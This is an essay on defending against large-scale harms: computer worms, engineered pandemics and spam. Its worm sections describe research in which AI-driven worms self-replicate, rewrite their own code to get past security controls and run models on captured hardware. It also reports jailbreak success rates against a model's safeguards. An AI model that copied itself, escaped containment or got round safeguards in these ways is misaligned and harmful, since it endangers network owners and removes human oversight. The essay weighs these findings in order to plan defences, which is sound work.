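On January 25, 2003, a worm called Slammer infected more than 90 percent of the computers vulnerable to it within ten minutes. In the first minute, the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm infected at least 75,000 computers, and their traffic disabled cash machines and delayed flights. Nobody could have organized a response within ten minutes, so only defenses already in place could help. The worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier.

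Other large worms also exploited flaws for which a repair already existed.

| Worm | Outbreak | Time since the repair came out | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Red | July 2001 | About a month | About 360,000 machines |
| Slammer | January 2003 | Six months | At least 75,000 machines |
| Conficker | November 2008 | About a month | Millions of machines |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | Two months | Hundreds of thousands of machines in 150 countries |
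| NotPetya | June 2017 | Three and a half months | Companies in about 65 countries |

WannaCry encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments and cost around $1 billion in total, though some estimates are several times higher. It slowed on the first day because Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, accidentally activated a kill switch. He noticed that the worm tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, and he registered the address for about $11 to track the infections. New copies of the worm stopped working whenever the address answered.

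NotPetya had no kill switch. It first spread through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, in an attack on Ukraine that Western governments blame on Russia's military. The worm soon reached multinational companies, where it did more than $10 billion of damage and led to lawsuits with insurers. It looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom could not recover the data. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network using one intact copy of a crucial database, which survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the office there offline.

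Installing the patch did not fully protect a company against NotPetya. The worm also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to enter others, including patched ones. One unpatched computer could therefore expose a company that had patched nearly all the others.

NotPetya's $10 billion in damage was about 0.01 percent of the world's economic output that year, far below the lasting loss of half the world's output that Bostrom counts as devastation. But NotPetya's makers were targeting one country, so its damage is weak evidence of what a worm could do if its maker wanted to cause as much damage as possible everywhere.

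### Why amateur worms faded

Around 2000, students could start worldwide worm outbreaks. A German teenager wrote the Sasser worm, which disrupted airlines and banks in 2004. Such outbreaks became rare in the second half of that decade, largely because software improved. In 2004 Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall by default, which blocked most uninvited connections. It also pushed users toward automatic updates. Later versions of Windows made programming mistakes much harder to exploit. Many households also installed routers that hid their computers from the open internet.

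Criminals' motives changed too. Someone who wants to rent out hijacked computers or steal passwords prefers to avoid the attention a fast worm attracts. The decline was also incomplete, as Conficker showed in 2008.

This is encouraging evidence that defense can work without controlling who may write software, but individual owners did little of the defending. A few companies changed the default settings on hundreds of millions of machines. This coordination by private intermediaries worked because most people used the same few products.

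WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on a break-in tool that the US National Security Agency had built and unknown hackers leaked in April 2017. This supports Buterin's complaint that central authorities are often a source of risk. It also shows how much skill a large worm by then required. AI may matter most here, since it could let amateurs write large worms again after better software had made that too hard for them.

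### The Toronto worm

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of ways to break in, so it cannot infect a machine on which none of them works. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026), by researchers led by a University of Toronto team, describes a worm without that limitation. The worm uses a language model to study each machine it meets, propose a way in, and try something else if that fails.

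The researchers used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-center graphics processor (GPU). Small models tend to lose track of long tasks and repeat failed attempts, so the team added software that split the work into stages, kept notes, looked up published information about known flaws, and handled much of the copying. They have withheld the model's name and many details of this software.

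The worm ran 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that resembled a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. On average it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and launched working copies on 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

The worm correctly identified a machine's weakness in 82 percent of attempts but took control in only 44 percent. Failures usually came from mistakes in the code the model wrote, but other copies of the worm could try the same machine again later. If each attempt had an independent 44 percent chance of success, five attempts would take over a machine about 94 percent of the time. Improving security enough to halve the success rate would lower that only to 71 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since some machines were much harder to take over than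 others, but the calculation shows why a worm that often fails can still take over most of a network.

The team also added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training. The worm could read the public advisories, and it took control in 41 of 67 attempts. It can therefore exploit flaws its model did not learn about in training, and any new advisory can help both the worm and the people who install patches.

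The worm spread much more slowly than Slammer. It took about five days to reach half of the 33-machine network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. At first it spread at a roughly constant pace instead of doubling, but the network was too small to show whether the worm would grow exponentially on the internet.

### What a network without defenders can show

Every machine on the test network had at least one planted weakness and could connect to all the others. None ran antivirus software, and nobody monitored the network. In a real company, a worm would spend much of its time on machines with no usable flaw. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable and the worm spent equally long on each, every success would take about ten times as many attempts. That would give someone more time to notice the unusual traffic, which the worm did nothing to hide.

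The experiment also simplified how the worm obtained computing power. The worm started with GPUs outside the network, which represented machines captured earlier. To run many trials at once, the researchers served all copies of the worm from a shared pool of GPUs, so it may have spread faster than it would have on stolen hardware alone. In a separate test of the step these trials skipped, the worm set up its own model on a captured GPU machine in 69 percent of 32 attempts.

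A criminal's worm might be stronger, because the researchers deliberately gave theirs no means of concealment and much stronger open-weight models now exist. The experiment is good evidence that AI can carry out the whole sequence of steps without human help, but it gives no estimate of how far such a worm would get against a company with ordinary defenses.

### Copying tests in other laboratories

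Earlier tests had covered parts of this sequence. In late 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had made running copies of themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials. The models were already on a computer they could control, so they did not have to break into one. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues used a set of tests called RepliBench to measure whether AI could obtain money and computers, steal model files, start copies and keep them running. They concluded that the five leading models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

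Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested whether AI models could hack computers and copy themselves. Within 12 months, the success rate of Anthropic's leading models rose from 6 to 81 percent, and that of OpenAI's from 0 to 33 percent, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Experts told Live Science that it was too soon to panic. Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor and cut off the models they host, so for worms, these results mainly suggest what open-weight models may soon be able to do.

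In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman asked whether a worm could do without powerful computers. They reported that a small model with 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) could get an AI model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. They also split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each.

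The 15 boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second. If attacking one target takes 200 replies of 500 tokens each, the boxes would need about three days per target, which fits the researchers' estimate that such a worm would take days to double. The researchers also calculated that two million captured boxes would have about the computing power of 40 data-center GPUs, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻. That is a tiny amount of computing power for an AI company, but it would be spread across homes worldwide, with no central machine to switch off.

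In their test of the full cycle, Zhou and Freeman placed a worm on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but not the whole chain. Their success at setting up a model rose from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent when they left notes for later copies. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate, but they call this a rough estimate.

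Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" (Nolan, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, 2026). He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs and instructed them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (Dispute Index, 2026) lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and notes that the model directing the worm ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small to run it.

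The worm was told to spread, so the experiment is weak evidence that an AI would decide by itself to escape. This matters little for the threat from human attackers, who would also tell their worm to spread. The lack of a login on the devices is a more serious limitation, and Zhou and Freeman treat their result as an upper limit on what would happen outside the laboratory. But badly protected devices are common. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked machines, had more than two million at its peak, many of them cheap TV boxes of the kind used in the experiment. The biggest limitation is the worm's reliance on a separate server, which gives defenders a central point to shut down. Nobody has yet shown such a worm running entirely on household devices.

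### What AI companies can and cannot stop

AI companies usually fight misuse by making their models refuse dangerous requests, limiting how fast customers can use them, and banning accounts. Guan and colleagues argue that these controls are "structurally irrelevant" to their worm because it runs an open-weight model on computers it has captured, so no company receives its requests or can refuse them. The attacker also doesn't pay for the computing, so in Herley's terms, the cost of trying one more target falls to almost nothing, even for a target that needs individual attention.

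The argument applies to models that people have already downloaded. A developer can still decide whether to publish the next one, and a state can restrict that decision. Such limits may not hold for long, but even a delay helps if defenders use it. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that five months later Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. In tests by this Anthropic team, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

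Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in this comparison. Still, the example shows that controlling AI capabilities and hardening systems can work together. Restricting access gave defenders a head start of about five months, but its value depends on how many owners install the patches before attackers find the same flaws.

### What many separate defenders can do

Dividing a network into sections is probably the most useful measure a company can take alone. Suppose each infected machine can reach 60 others and takes over 5 percent of them before someone cleans it. Each one then infects three more on average, and the outbreak grows. If the company divides its network so that each machine can reach only 15 others, the average falls to 0.75, and an outbreak dies out after infecting about four machines. Division works whatever flaw the worm uses, so it is especially valuable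 against a worm that can change its approach. Guan and colleagues expect that even basic division would have greatly limited their worm.

The barriers have to be outside the machines they protect. In the Toronto experiment, the worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get past security controls on a captured computer, so the researchers put their containment where the worm could not reach it. A company can similarly use network equipment to enforce the divisions between parts of its network.

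Defenders can also concentrate on the machines that the worm needs. Only five of the 33 Toronto machines were designated as having GPUs, and copies elsewhere depended on such machines for their reasoning. A company that protects its own GPU machines well and blocks connections to unfamiliar ones outside could leave copies on its other machines unable to plan an attack. This defense will become less effective as ordinary devices become able to run capable models.

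Fast repair is harder for separate owners. WannaCry's victims had 59 days to install the update, but the Toronto worm could use a new advisory within hours, much faster than most businesses install repairs. Automatic updates would close most of the gap, but the updates themselves can cause harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, and NotPetya first arrived as an update. A supplier can reduce the risk by updating a small group of customers first, but this leaves the others exposed for longer.

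Updates also don't fix reused passwords or badly configured systems. The Toronto worm exploited weaknesses of this broader kind about as often as specific published flaws, at 55 and 52 percent respectively. Owners have to find these weaknesses themselves, and AI tools that search a company's own network could do much of that work.

Varied software limits how far a conventional worm can spread. If a country's computers were divided equally among ten unrelated operating systems, a worm that exploited a flaw in one could reach only a tenth of them. Variety protects less against an AI-driven worm, since the Toronto program spread across Linux, Windows and smart devices in the same run. It may still slow such a worm, because the program's success rate ranged from 34 percent in the worst category of attack to 72 percent in the best.

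Flawless software would be a stronger defense than either variety or speed, and formal verification offers something close to it for particular properties. Testing shows that a program behaved correctly on the inputs someone tried, while a computer-checked proof shows that it will do so on every input the proof covers. The obstacle has been labor; proving the core of the seL4 operating system correct took about 20 person-years.

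In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to write such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries (Anthropic, 2026, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs. For a library used with RISC-V chips, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The Slammer and WannaCry worms both exploited memory errors.

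A proof of this kind partly meets Garfinkel and Dafoe's condition that attacks on a fully protected point must fail, because even attackers with better AI cannot find a memory error where none exists. One proof also protects every program that uses the library in the way the proof covers, so thousands of owners benefit just by installing the current version. But the proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down, for inputs within its limits. A verified program with the password "admin" is still easy to break into. In addition, 123 libraries are a small part of the software in use.

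The cheapest devices are the hardest to protect. The owner of a TV box rarely knows that it needs a security update, its maker may have stopped issuing them, and an infected box often still plays films normally. Even if a worm spread slowly enough to give defenders weeks, nobody would use that time to fix these devices. Owners also suffer little of the harm when their devices attack others. Since April 2024, British law has banned makers of connected consumer devices from shipping them with easily guessed default passwords and required them to say how long they will provide security updates. The law doesn't restrict which AI models people can run, but it covers only devices sold in Britain, and a worm can spread from devices sold anywhere.

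## Trials and field evidence on defenses against engineered pandemics

An airborne virus does permanent harm when it kills people, whereas the owner of an infected TV box can throw it away. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in its first two years. A pathogen engineered to do harm could be deadlier.

AI adds to this danger if it lets more people make such a pathogen. Researchers measure "uplift", or how much better people do with AI than with the internet alone.

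### How much AI helps would-be makers of pathogens

AI greatly improves novices' performance on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked on difficult problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Nearly 90 percent reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

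Laboratory work has shown much less. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks on tasks that stood in for making a virus. Half of them could use leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pooling results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62.

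A new trial with newer models might find more uplift, although some people took this result to mean that AI cannot supply practical laboratory skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat records. Only 29 people in the AI group had taken a workable plan into the laboratory, about half as many as the original analysis suggested, and 12 of those 29 succeeded at that stage. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the AI. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

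Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on attackers' inexperience for security, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety tests give false reassurance when they assume inexperience is a barrier.

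Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models treats them as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known biological or chemical weapons. It judges that they cannot yet replace the few world-leading specialists whom a novel weapon would require. Reviewers found the strongest model too optimistic about its own plans, and users without expertise tended to miss its errors. When Anthropic tested a newer model in November, it asked teams of biologists to produce research plans, and none scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents, agreed that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but doubts in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that this kind of testing will reveal in advance which model crosses it.

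AI helps defenders too. In one of Anthropic's September tests, teams of biologists had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. With AI, teams without a plant disease specialist came close to matching those with one.

Evidence from actual use is harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that it stopped five possible attempts between December 2025 and August 2026 to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more dangerous, which some scientists do to prepare for pandemics. Anthropic saw the cases as evidence that researchers linked to hostile states routinely evade its controls, not as a sign of imminent attacks.

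Those controls can be very strict: Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. But many specialized biology tools come from other developers, and Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools that found safeguards in only 3 percent. Company controls can therefore reduce the number of attempts but not end them, so other defenses have to deal with the rest.

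### Masks and respirators

A surgical mask catches some of the particles that carry a virus but leaks at the edges. A respirator seals against the face, and the common N95 type filters out at least 95 percent of test particles. Elastomeric respirators are made of rubber or silicone and have replaceable filters, so each can be used for months or years. US workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted half-face respirator lets in no more than a tenth of the particles in the surrounding air, and a full-face one no more than a fiftieth.

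Randomized trials have found much smaller benefits than these figures suggest. The first three trials in the table were among the general public and the other two among health workers.

| Trial | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2020 | 4,862 | Advice to wear surgical masks outside the home, against no such advice | Covid infection in 1.8% against 2.1% |
| Bangladesh, 2020–21 | 342,183 in 600 villages | Free masks and promotion, against neither | Confirmed Covid with symptoms in 0.68% against 0.76% |
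| Norway, 2023 | 4,647 | Surgical masks in public for two weeks, against none | Self-reported respiratory symptoms in 8.9% against 12.2% |
| United States, 2011–15 | 2,862 health workers | N95s near sick patients, against medical masks | Flu in 8.2% against 7.2% per season |
| Four countries, 2020–22 | 1,009 health workers | N95s, against medical masks | Covid in 9.3% against 10.5% |

Only the Norwegian result is clearly larger than chance would produce, and it relies on self-reported symptoms. Participants knew whether they had worn a mask, which could have influenced their reports.

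The Bangladesh mask trial is the largest and most informative. Staff handed out masks, reminded people to wear them and enlisted village leaders, which raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 percent. Confirmed symptomatic cases fell by about 9 percent overall, and by 35 percent among people over 60 in villages that received surgical masks. If the overall benefit grew in proportion to use, universal wearing would cut cases by about a third, but the trial didn't test that.

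Critics of the trial, including the computer scientist Benjamin Recht, pointed out that the two groups had nearly the same number of cases, 1,086 with the program and 1,106 without. The rates differed because staff had enrolled more people in the masked villages. The staff knew which villages those were, so how they recruited households may explain some or all of the effect.

These trials measured the effect of asking people to wear masks, not how well masks filter. Most of the Danish participants did not fully follow the advice. The American health workers had to wear their N95s only near patients with respiratory illness, so they could still catch flu at lunch or at home. A 2023 Cochrane review, which pooled medical trials, concluded that masks in the community probably make little or no difference. Cochrane's editor-in-chief then explained that the review had examined programs to promote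 masks and could not show that masks themselves don't work.

No trial has tested the situation that matters most here, in which people wear well-fitted respirators for most of the day because they fear for their lives. The case for respirators against an engineered pandemic therefore rests on measurements of filters and seals. The trials serve as a warning that people may not use respirators properly.

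### Cleaner air

Cleaning the air requires no action from the people who breathe it. Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, filters remove particles, and germicidal ultraviolet light damages viruses and bacteria so that they can no longer infect anyone. Engineers compare the three by how many times an hour each in effect replaces the air in a room.

Suppose a classroom of 200 cubic meters has well-mixed air and two air changes an hour. A homemade purifier, made by taping a fan to four furnace filters, cleans about 1,000 cubic meters an hour, which adds the equivalent of five air changes. The concentration of virus falls to 29 percent of its original level. A pupil's risk of infection would fall from 10 percent to about 3 percent, but if exposure were heavy enough to make the original risk 99 percent, it would fall only to 73 percent. Air cleaning therefore cuts risk by a smaller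 proportion when the virus is more contagious. It also does little for someone face to face with a sick person, because they inhale the virus before it reaches the filter.

In a 2022 study led by Ewan Eadie at the University of Dundee, researchers continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber with three air changes an hour. Lamps that emit far-ultraviolet light, which barely penetrates the outer layer of the skin, cut the bacteria in the air by 98.4 percent. This was equivalent to 184 extra air changes an hour, far more than a building could achieve with fans. A later American study found that such lamps cut infectious airborne virus by 99.8 percent in a room where people cleaned mouse cages. The lamps also produce some ozone, so rooms with them still need fresh air.

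Trials that counted infections have had less impressive results. In the early 1940s, ultraviolet lamps near the ceilings of schools around Philadelphia seemed to protect pupils well against measles. Later school trials mostly failed to repeat the result, probably in part because children infected one another on the bus. In four Australian care homes, residents had about 9 percent fewer respiratory infections in periods when germicidal lamps were on, a difference that chance could explain. A second analysis of the weekly counts found a clearer reduction of about 12 percent. Another Australian trial put purifiers in the bedrooms of 135 care home residents. Fewer fell ill while the purifiers contained filters, but this difference could also be due to chance.

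A study of more than 10,000 Italian classrooms found much lower rates of Covid in the 316 with mechanical ventilation, and the rates fell further as airflow rose. But ventilation was not assigned at random, and schools that could afford it may have differed in other ways.

The gap between results in chambers and in care homes is probably due in large part to coverage. If half of a resident's exposure happens in rooms without lamps, even perfect lamps can remove only the other half. This suggests treating every shared space, which a single household or school cannot do.

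### Home tests, sewage and vaccines

Masks and air cleaning work without knowledge of the pathogen, but a home test has to be designed for it. The United States authorized its first over-the-counter home test for Covid in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

Once tests exist, mass testing can slow an outbreak if people who test positive stay home. Slovakia tested most of its population over a few weekends in late 2020, and a study estimated that infections in the counties tested twice fell by 58 percent within about a week. But Slovakia also closed schools and restaurants around the same time, and the government required people without a negative test to stay home.

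Sewage can reveal an outbreak that no patient has reported. In 2013 Israeli monitors found poliovirus in sewage although nobody had been paralyzed. The government gave an oral vaccine to more than 900,000 children, and no case of paralysis followed. Those monitors knew which virus to look for. To find a new one, a laboratory has to read all the genetic material in a sample and look for sequences that are becoming more common. The nonprofit SecureBio runs a program of this kind. Sewage monitoring requires nothing of households, but somebody has to pay for it continuously, including in years without an outbreak.

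Vaccines take longest. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the sequence, and most of the following eleven months went to testing and production. An open recipe would shorten only part of that process. In 2020 a group of American scientists called RaDVaC published instructions for a nasal vaccine and took it themselves, but no controlled trial has shown that it prevents Covid. Local manufacture can work, as it did for Corbevax, which researchers in Texas developed without a patent. An Indian company produced it and tens of millions of Indian children received it, but this involved formal trials and a large government order.

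Defenses too weak to stop an outbreak can still slow it until a vaccine is ready. Suppose a new virus has infected 1,000 people, cases double every three days, and a vaccine is 100 days away. At that pace the virus would run out of people to infect after about ten weeks. If masks and cleaner air cut transmission by about 60 percent, cases would double only about every 15 days, and after 100 days there would be about 100,000 cases. That would still be a serious epidemic, but the vaccine would arrive in time for nearly everyone.

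### Three plans that rely on these defenses

Buterin's *d/acc* describes a successful defense against an imagined pandemic in 2042. Sewage monitoring and social media analysis have already stopped two outbreaks. When a new virus appears, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put the chance of at least 10,000 cases at 60 percent. Pocket air testers receive an update within a day of the virus's identification, and instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility are due within weeks. Most people do nothing special because filters already clean most indoor air. Two months later the outbreak is over, because 60 percent of people wore a mask when their tester beeped and stayed home if they tested positive.

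The 60 percent figure is plausible only if the filters also cut transmission substantially. Even if the precautions worked perfectly, the other 40 percent of people would still infect one another. With random mixing, the reproduction number would fall to 0.4 times its earlier value, so the filters must already have brought it below 2.5 for the outbreak to shrink. For a virus like the original Covid strain, with a reproduction number of 3, the filters would have to cut transmission by a sixth. For a virus as contagious as measles, with a reproduction number of about 15, they would have to cut it by five sixths, which no trial of air cleaning in ordinary buildings has come close to showing.

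The air tester is also further from ready than the rest. In 2023 engineers at Washington University in St. Louis built a monitor that detects the Covid virus in room air within five minutes, but it is about a foot wide and works only for that virus. A pocket version would need a very low false alarm rate. If it tested the air every 15 minutes for 16 hours a day and gave a false alarm in 1 percent of tests, its owner would have a 47 percent chance of at least one false alarm each day, and would probably soon stop putting on a mask when it went off.

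Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT and a co-founder of SecureBio, gives governments a larger role. In his 2022 paper *Delay, Detect, Defend*, he expects that thousands of people will become able to release a pandemic virus. To delay that, he proposes an international ban on experiments that identify new pandemic viruses, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and liability for those who cause catastrophes. For detection, he proposes sequencing sewage and samples from travelers. For defense, he wants protective equipment that reliably keeps essential workers from catching anything, and germicidal lights in buildings. Much of the defense would happen in separate workplaces, but delay and detection depend on public rules and money.

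In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who directs biosecurity grants at the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), proposed a plan based on respirators, buildings with protected air, early detection, and rapid development of medicines and vaccines. He puts the most weight on physical barriers because an attacker can change a pathogen in many ways, but it still has to get through the filter. Elastomeric respirators suit this plan because they can be stored for many years. If each cost $30 with filters, enough for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, compared with the trillions of dollars the US government spent responding to Covid.

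Someone has to buy respirators before they are needed, and the record on that is poor. The US government handed out most of the N95s in its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. By early 2020 the stockpile held about 1 percent of the number officials thought a severe pandemic would require in a year. Households could avoid this problem by buying their own respirators for the price of a dinner out, but few do so when no outbreak is in the news.

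### Slow-acting pathogens

HIV spread among people for decades before doctors described AIDS in 1981, because those infected usually feel well for years. An airborne pathogen with even a much shorter silent period would defeat any defense that starts with the first patients. If infections doubled every three days and nobody fell ill for 60 days, about a million people would be infected before the first of them saw a doctor and respirators were handed out.

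Air cleaning works during the silent period because it can run before anyone knows about the virus. If it lengthened the doubling time from three days to 15, the virus would have infected about 16 people after 60 days instead of a million. Sequencing would also help. In a city of ten million, with cases doubling every three days, a program that could detect a new virus once one person in 1,000 had caught it would do so after about 40 days, or 20 days before the first symptoms. Whether a program can do this depends on how many places it samples and how much sequencing it pays for.

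### Low uptake

In the Bangladeshi villages where a program provided free masks, reminders and the support of village leaders, 58 percent of people still didn't wear a mask properly. In the United States, only about 17 percent of the population took the updated Covid booster offered from September 2022, though it was free and easy to get. By then many people had recovered from Covid and expected a mild illness. People would probably take more care against a disease that killed a third of its victims, but the virus could spread widely before they had seen enough deaths to be convinced.

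Defenses that need no daily decision avoid much of this problem. A century ago, households could boil their own drinking water, but chlorination at the waterworks protected people who never thought about it, and deaths from typhoid fell sharply. Clean air could work the same way if building codes required it. Without such a code, landlords pay for the filters while tenants and visitors benefit, so many buildings will be left unprotected.

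### Workers who can't stay home

A family can live on stored food for weeks, but only if other people keep the power and water running, and those workers face repeated exposure. If each shift during a severe wave carried a 2 percent risk of infection without protection, about 70 percent of workers would be infected over 60 shifts. A respirator that let in a tenth of the virus would lower that to about 11 percent, and one that let in a fiftieth to about 2 percent, provided workers kept them on during their shifts.

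Essential workers can't wear protective equipment all the time, because they have to eat. They can also catch the disease at home, so protecting them means equipping their families too. Employers can sometimes separate workers from everyone else. In spring 2020, dozens of New York grid operators agreed to live at their control centers for weeks. That works for a few dozen people in a control room, but not for the millions who grow, process and deliver food.

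Fear could keep workers home before illness does. In a 2005 survey of health department workers in Maryland, nearly half said they would probably not report for duty in a flu pandemic. Reliable respirators matter partly because workers who trust their equipment have less reason to stay home. Workers need to have the equipment and practice using it before an outbreak starts.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against building bacteria from the opposite forms. They expected such "mirror bacteria" to be at least a decade away. They worried that immune systems might largely fail to recognize these bacteria, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not attack them. Mirror bacteria might then persist in soil and water and infect people, animals and plants.

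The reproduction number is of little use in assessing such a threat, because people could catch it from dust or a cut without contact with an infected person. Isolation and testing would not end the outbreak, and precautions might have to continue indefinitely. Snyder-Beattie considers this the worst case, and thinks respirators and filtered buildings could keep many people alive while scientists worked on treatments. Respirators and filters would not protect crops or forests.

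The 38 scientists therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders not support attempts to do so. This is feasible for now because only a few advanced laboratories could make progress toward mirror bacteria, and those laboratories depend on funders who can refuse. If AI did much of the specialists' work, more groups could try, and restraint by a few laboratories would no longer be enough.

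## Spam and harms to things nobody owns

Unlike a mirror bacterium, a single spam email wastes only a few seconds of its recipient's time, and defenders have had three decades of practice against billions of messages a day. They brought spam under control without restricting who may write or send email. But cheap automation also threatens things that have no such defenders, like the time of people who maintain free software and the public's trust in photographs.

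### How mail providers contained spam

The security company Kaspersky (2026) classified 45 percent of the world's email in 2025 as spam. Most of it never reaches an inbox. Kumaran (2023) reports in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that Gmail stops more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. At most about 15 million a day would then get through. Gmail had more than 2.5 billion users by late 2024, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, so the average user would see at most about two a year. Many people see more than that. Google can count only the spam it recognizes, so the true blocking rate is probably lower.

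Mail servers share lists of addresses that send spam, and a server can refuse a connection from a listed address without reading the message. Spamhaus, a nonprofit, runs some of the most widely used lists. Filters then examine the remaining mail. Each time someone presses "report spam," the provider's software gets another example to learn from. Someone running a filter at home could train it only on their own mail. 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024) describes a language model, trained on spam and phishing, that helps Gmail block 20 percent more spam and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports a day.

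Providers also check who sent a message. The original design of email lets anyone write any address in the "from" line. With authentication, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) publishes a key that the receiving server uses to check a signature on each message. After Gmail began requiring some form of authentication in 2022, its users received 75 percent fewer unauthenticated messages. Since February 2024, anyone who sends Gmail users 5,000 or more messages a day has had to authenticate them, make unsubscribing easy and keep spam complaints below a set rate. Yahoo introduced similar requirements. Gmail began rejecting more of the mail that breaks its rules in November 2025, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

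Spammers have adopted AI too. By a conservative estimate, language models wrote 51 percent of the spam in one large collection of malicious emails by April 2025, but only about 14 percent of the messages in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier. Filters that rely mainly on wording are vulnerable to this change. In one experiment, a language model rewrote spam for 0.17 cents a message, and SpamAssassin, a free filter, let through up to 73.7 percent of it.

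Rewriting a message doesn't change the address it comes from or the site it links to, which may be why better filters still work well. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, tested ten complete filtering products in the third quarter of 2026. Nine earned certification, and one caught 99.994 percent of spam without blocking any legitimate mail. The makers of half the products they tested kept their results private, so the published scores may overstate how well filters work.

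Some of the hard-to-block phishing emails came from authenticated senders. One posed as a Romanian bank but carried a valid signature from an unrelated domain. Authentication identifies the domain that sent a message but doesn't show whether its owner is honest. Filters are also much weaker against mail written for one person. The university filter that caught only one of 3,949 personalized phishing emails could not use thousands of reports of the same message.

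### Cutting off a host and finding the banks

In November 2008, two internet carriers disconnected McColo, a hosting company in California, after seeing the results of a *Washington Post* investigation. McColo hosted the machines that controlled six major botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Attempts to deliver spam fell by about 60 percent, according to Spamhaus. When McColo briefly regained a connection through another carrier, the botnets started sending again.

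The drop was temporary, and not everyone noticed it. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009), Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge examined the mail reaching a British internet provider and asked whether the shutdown had removed only spam that was easy to block. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) reports that he found some defenses became less effective afterward.

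Suppose a provider receives 100 spam messages. Blocklists stop 80, filters stop 15, and five reach inboxes. If a shutdown removes 60 of the messages that the blocklists would have stopped, the same five still arrive. The blocklists now stop 20 of 40 messages instead of 80 of 100, so they look less effective even though they haven't changed.

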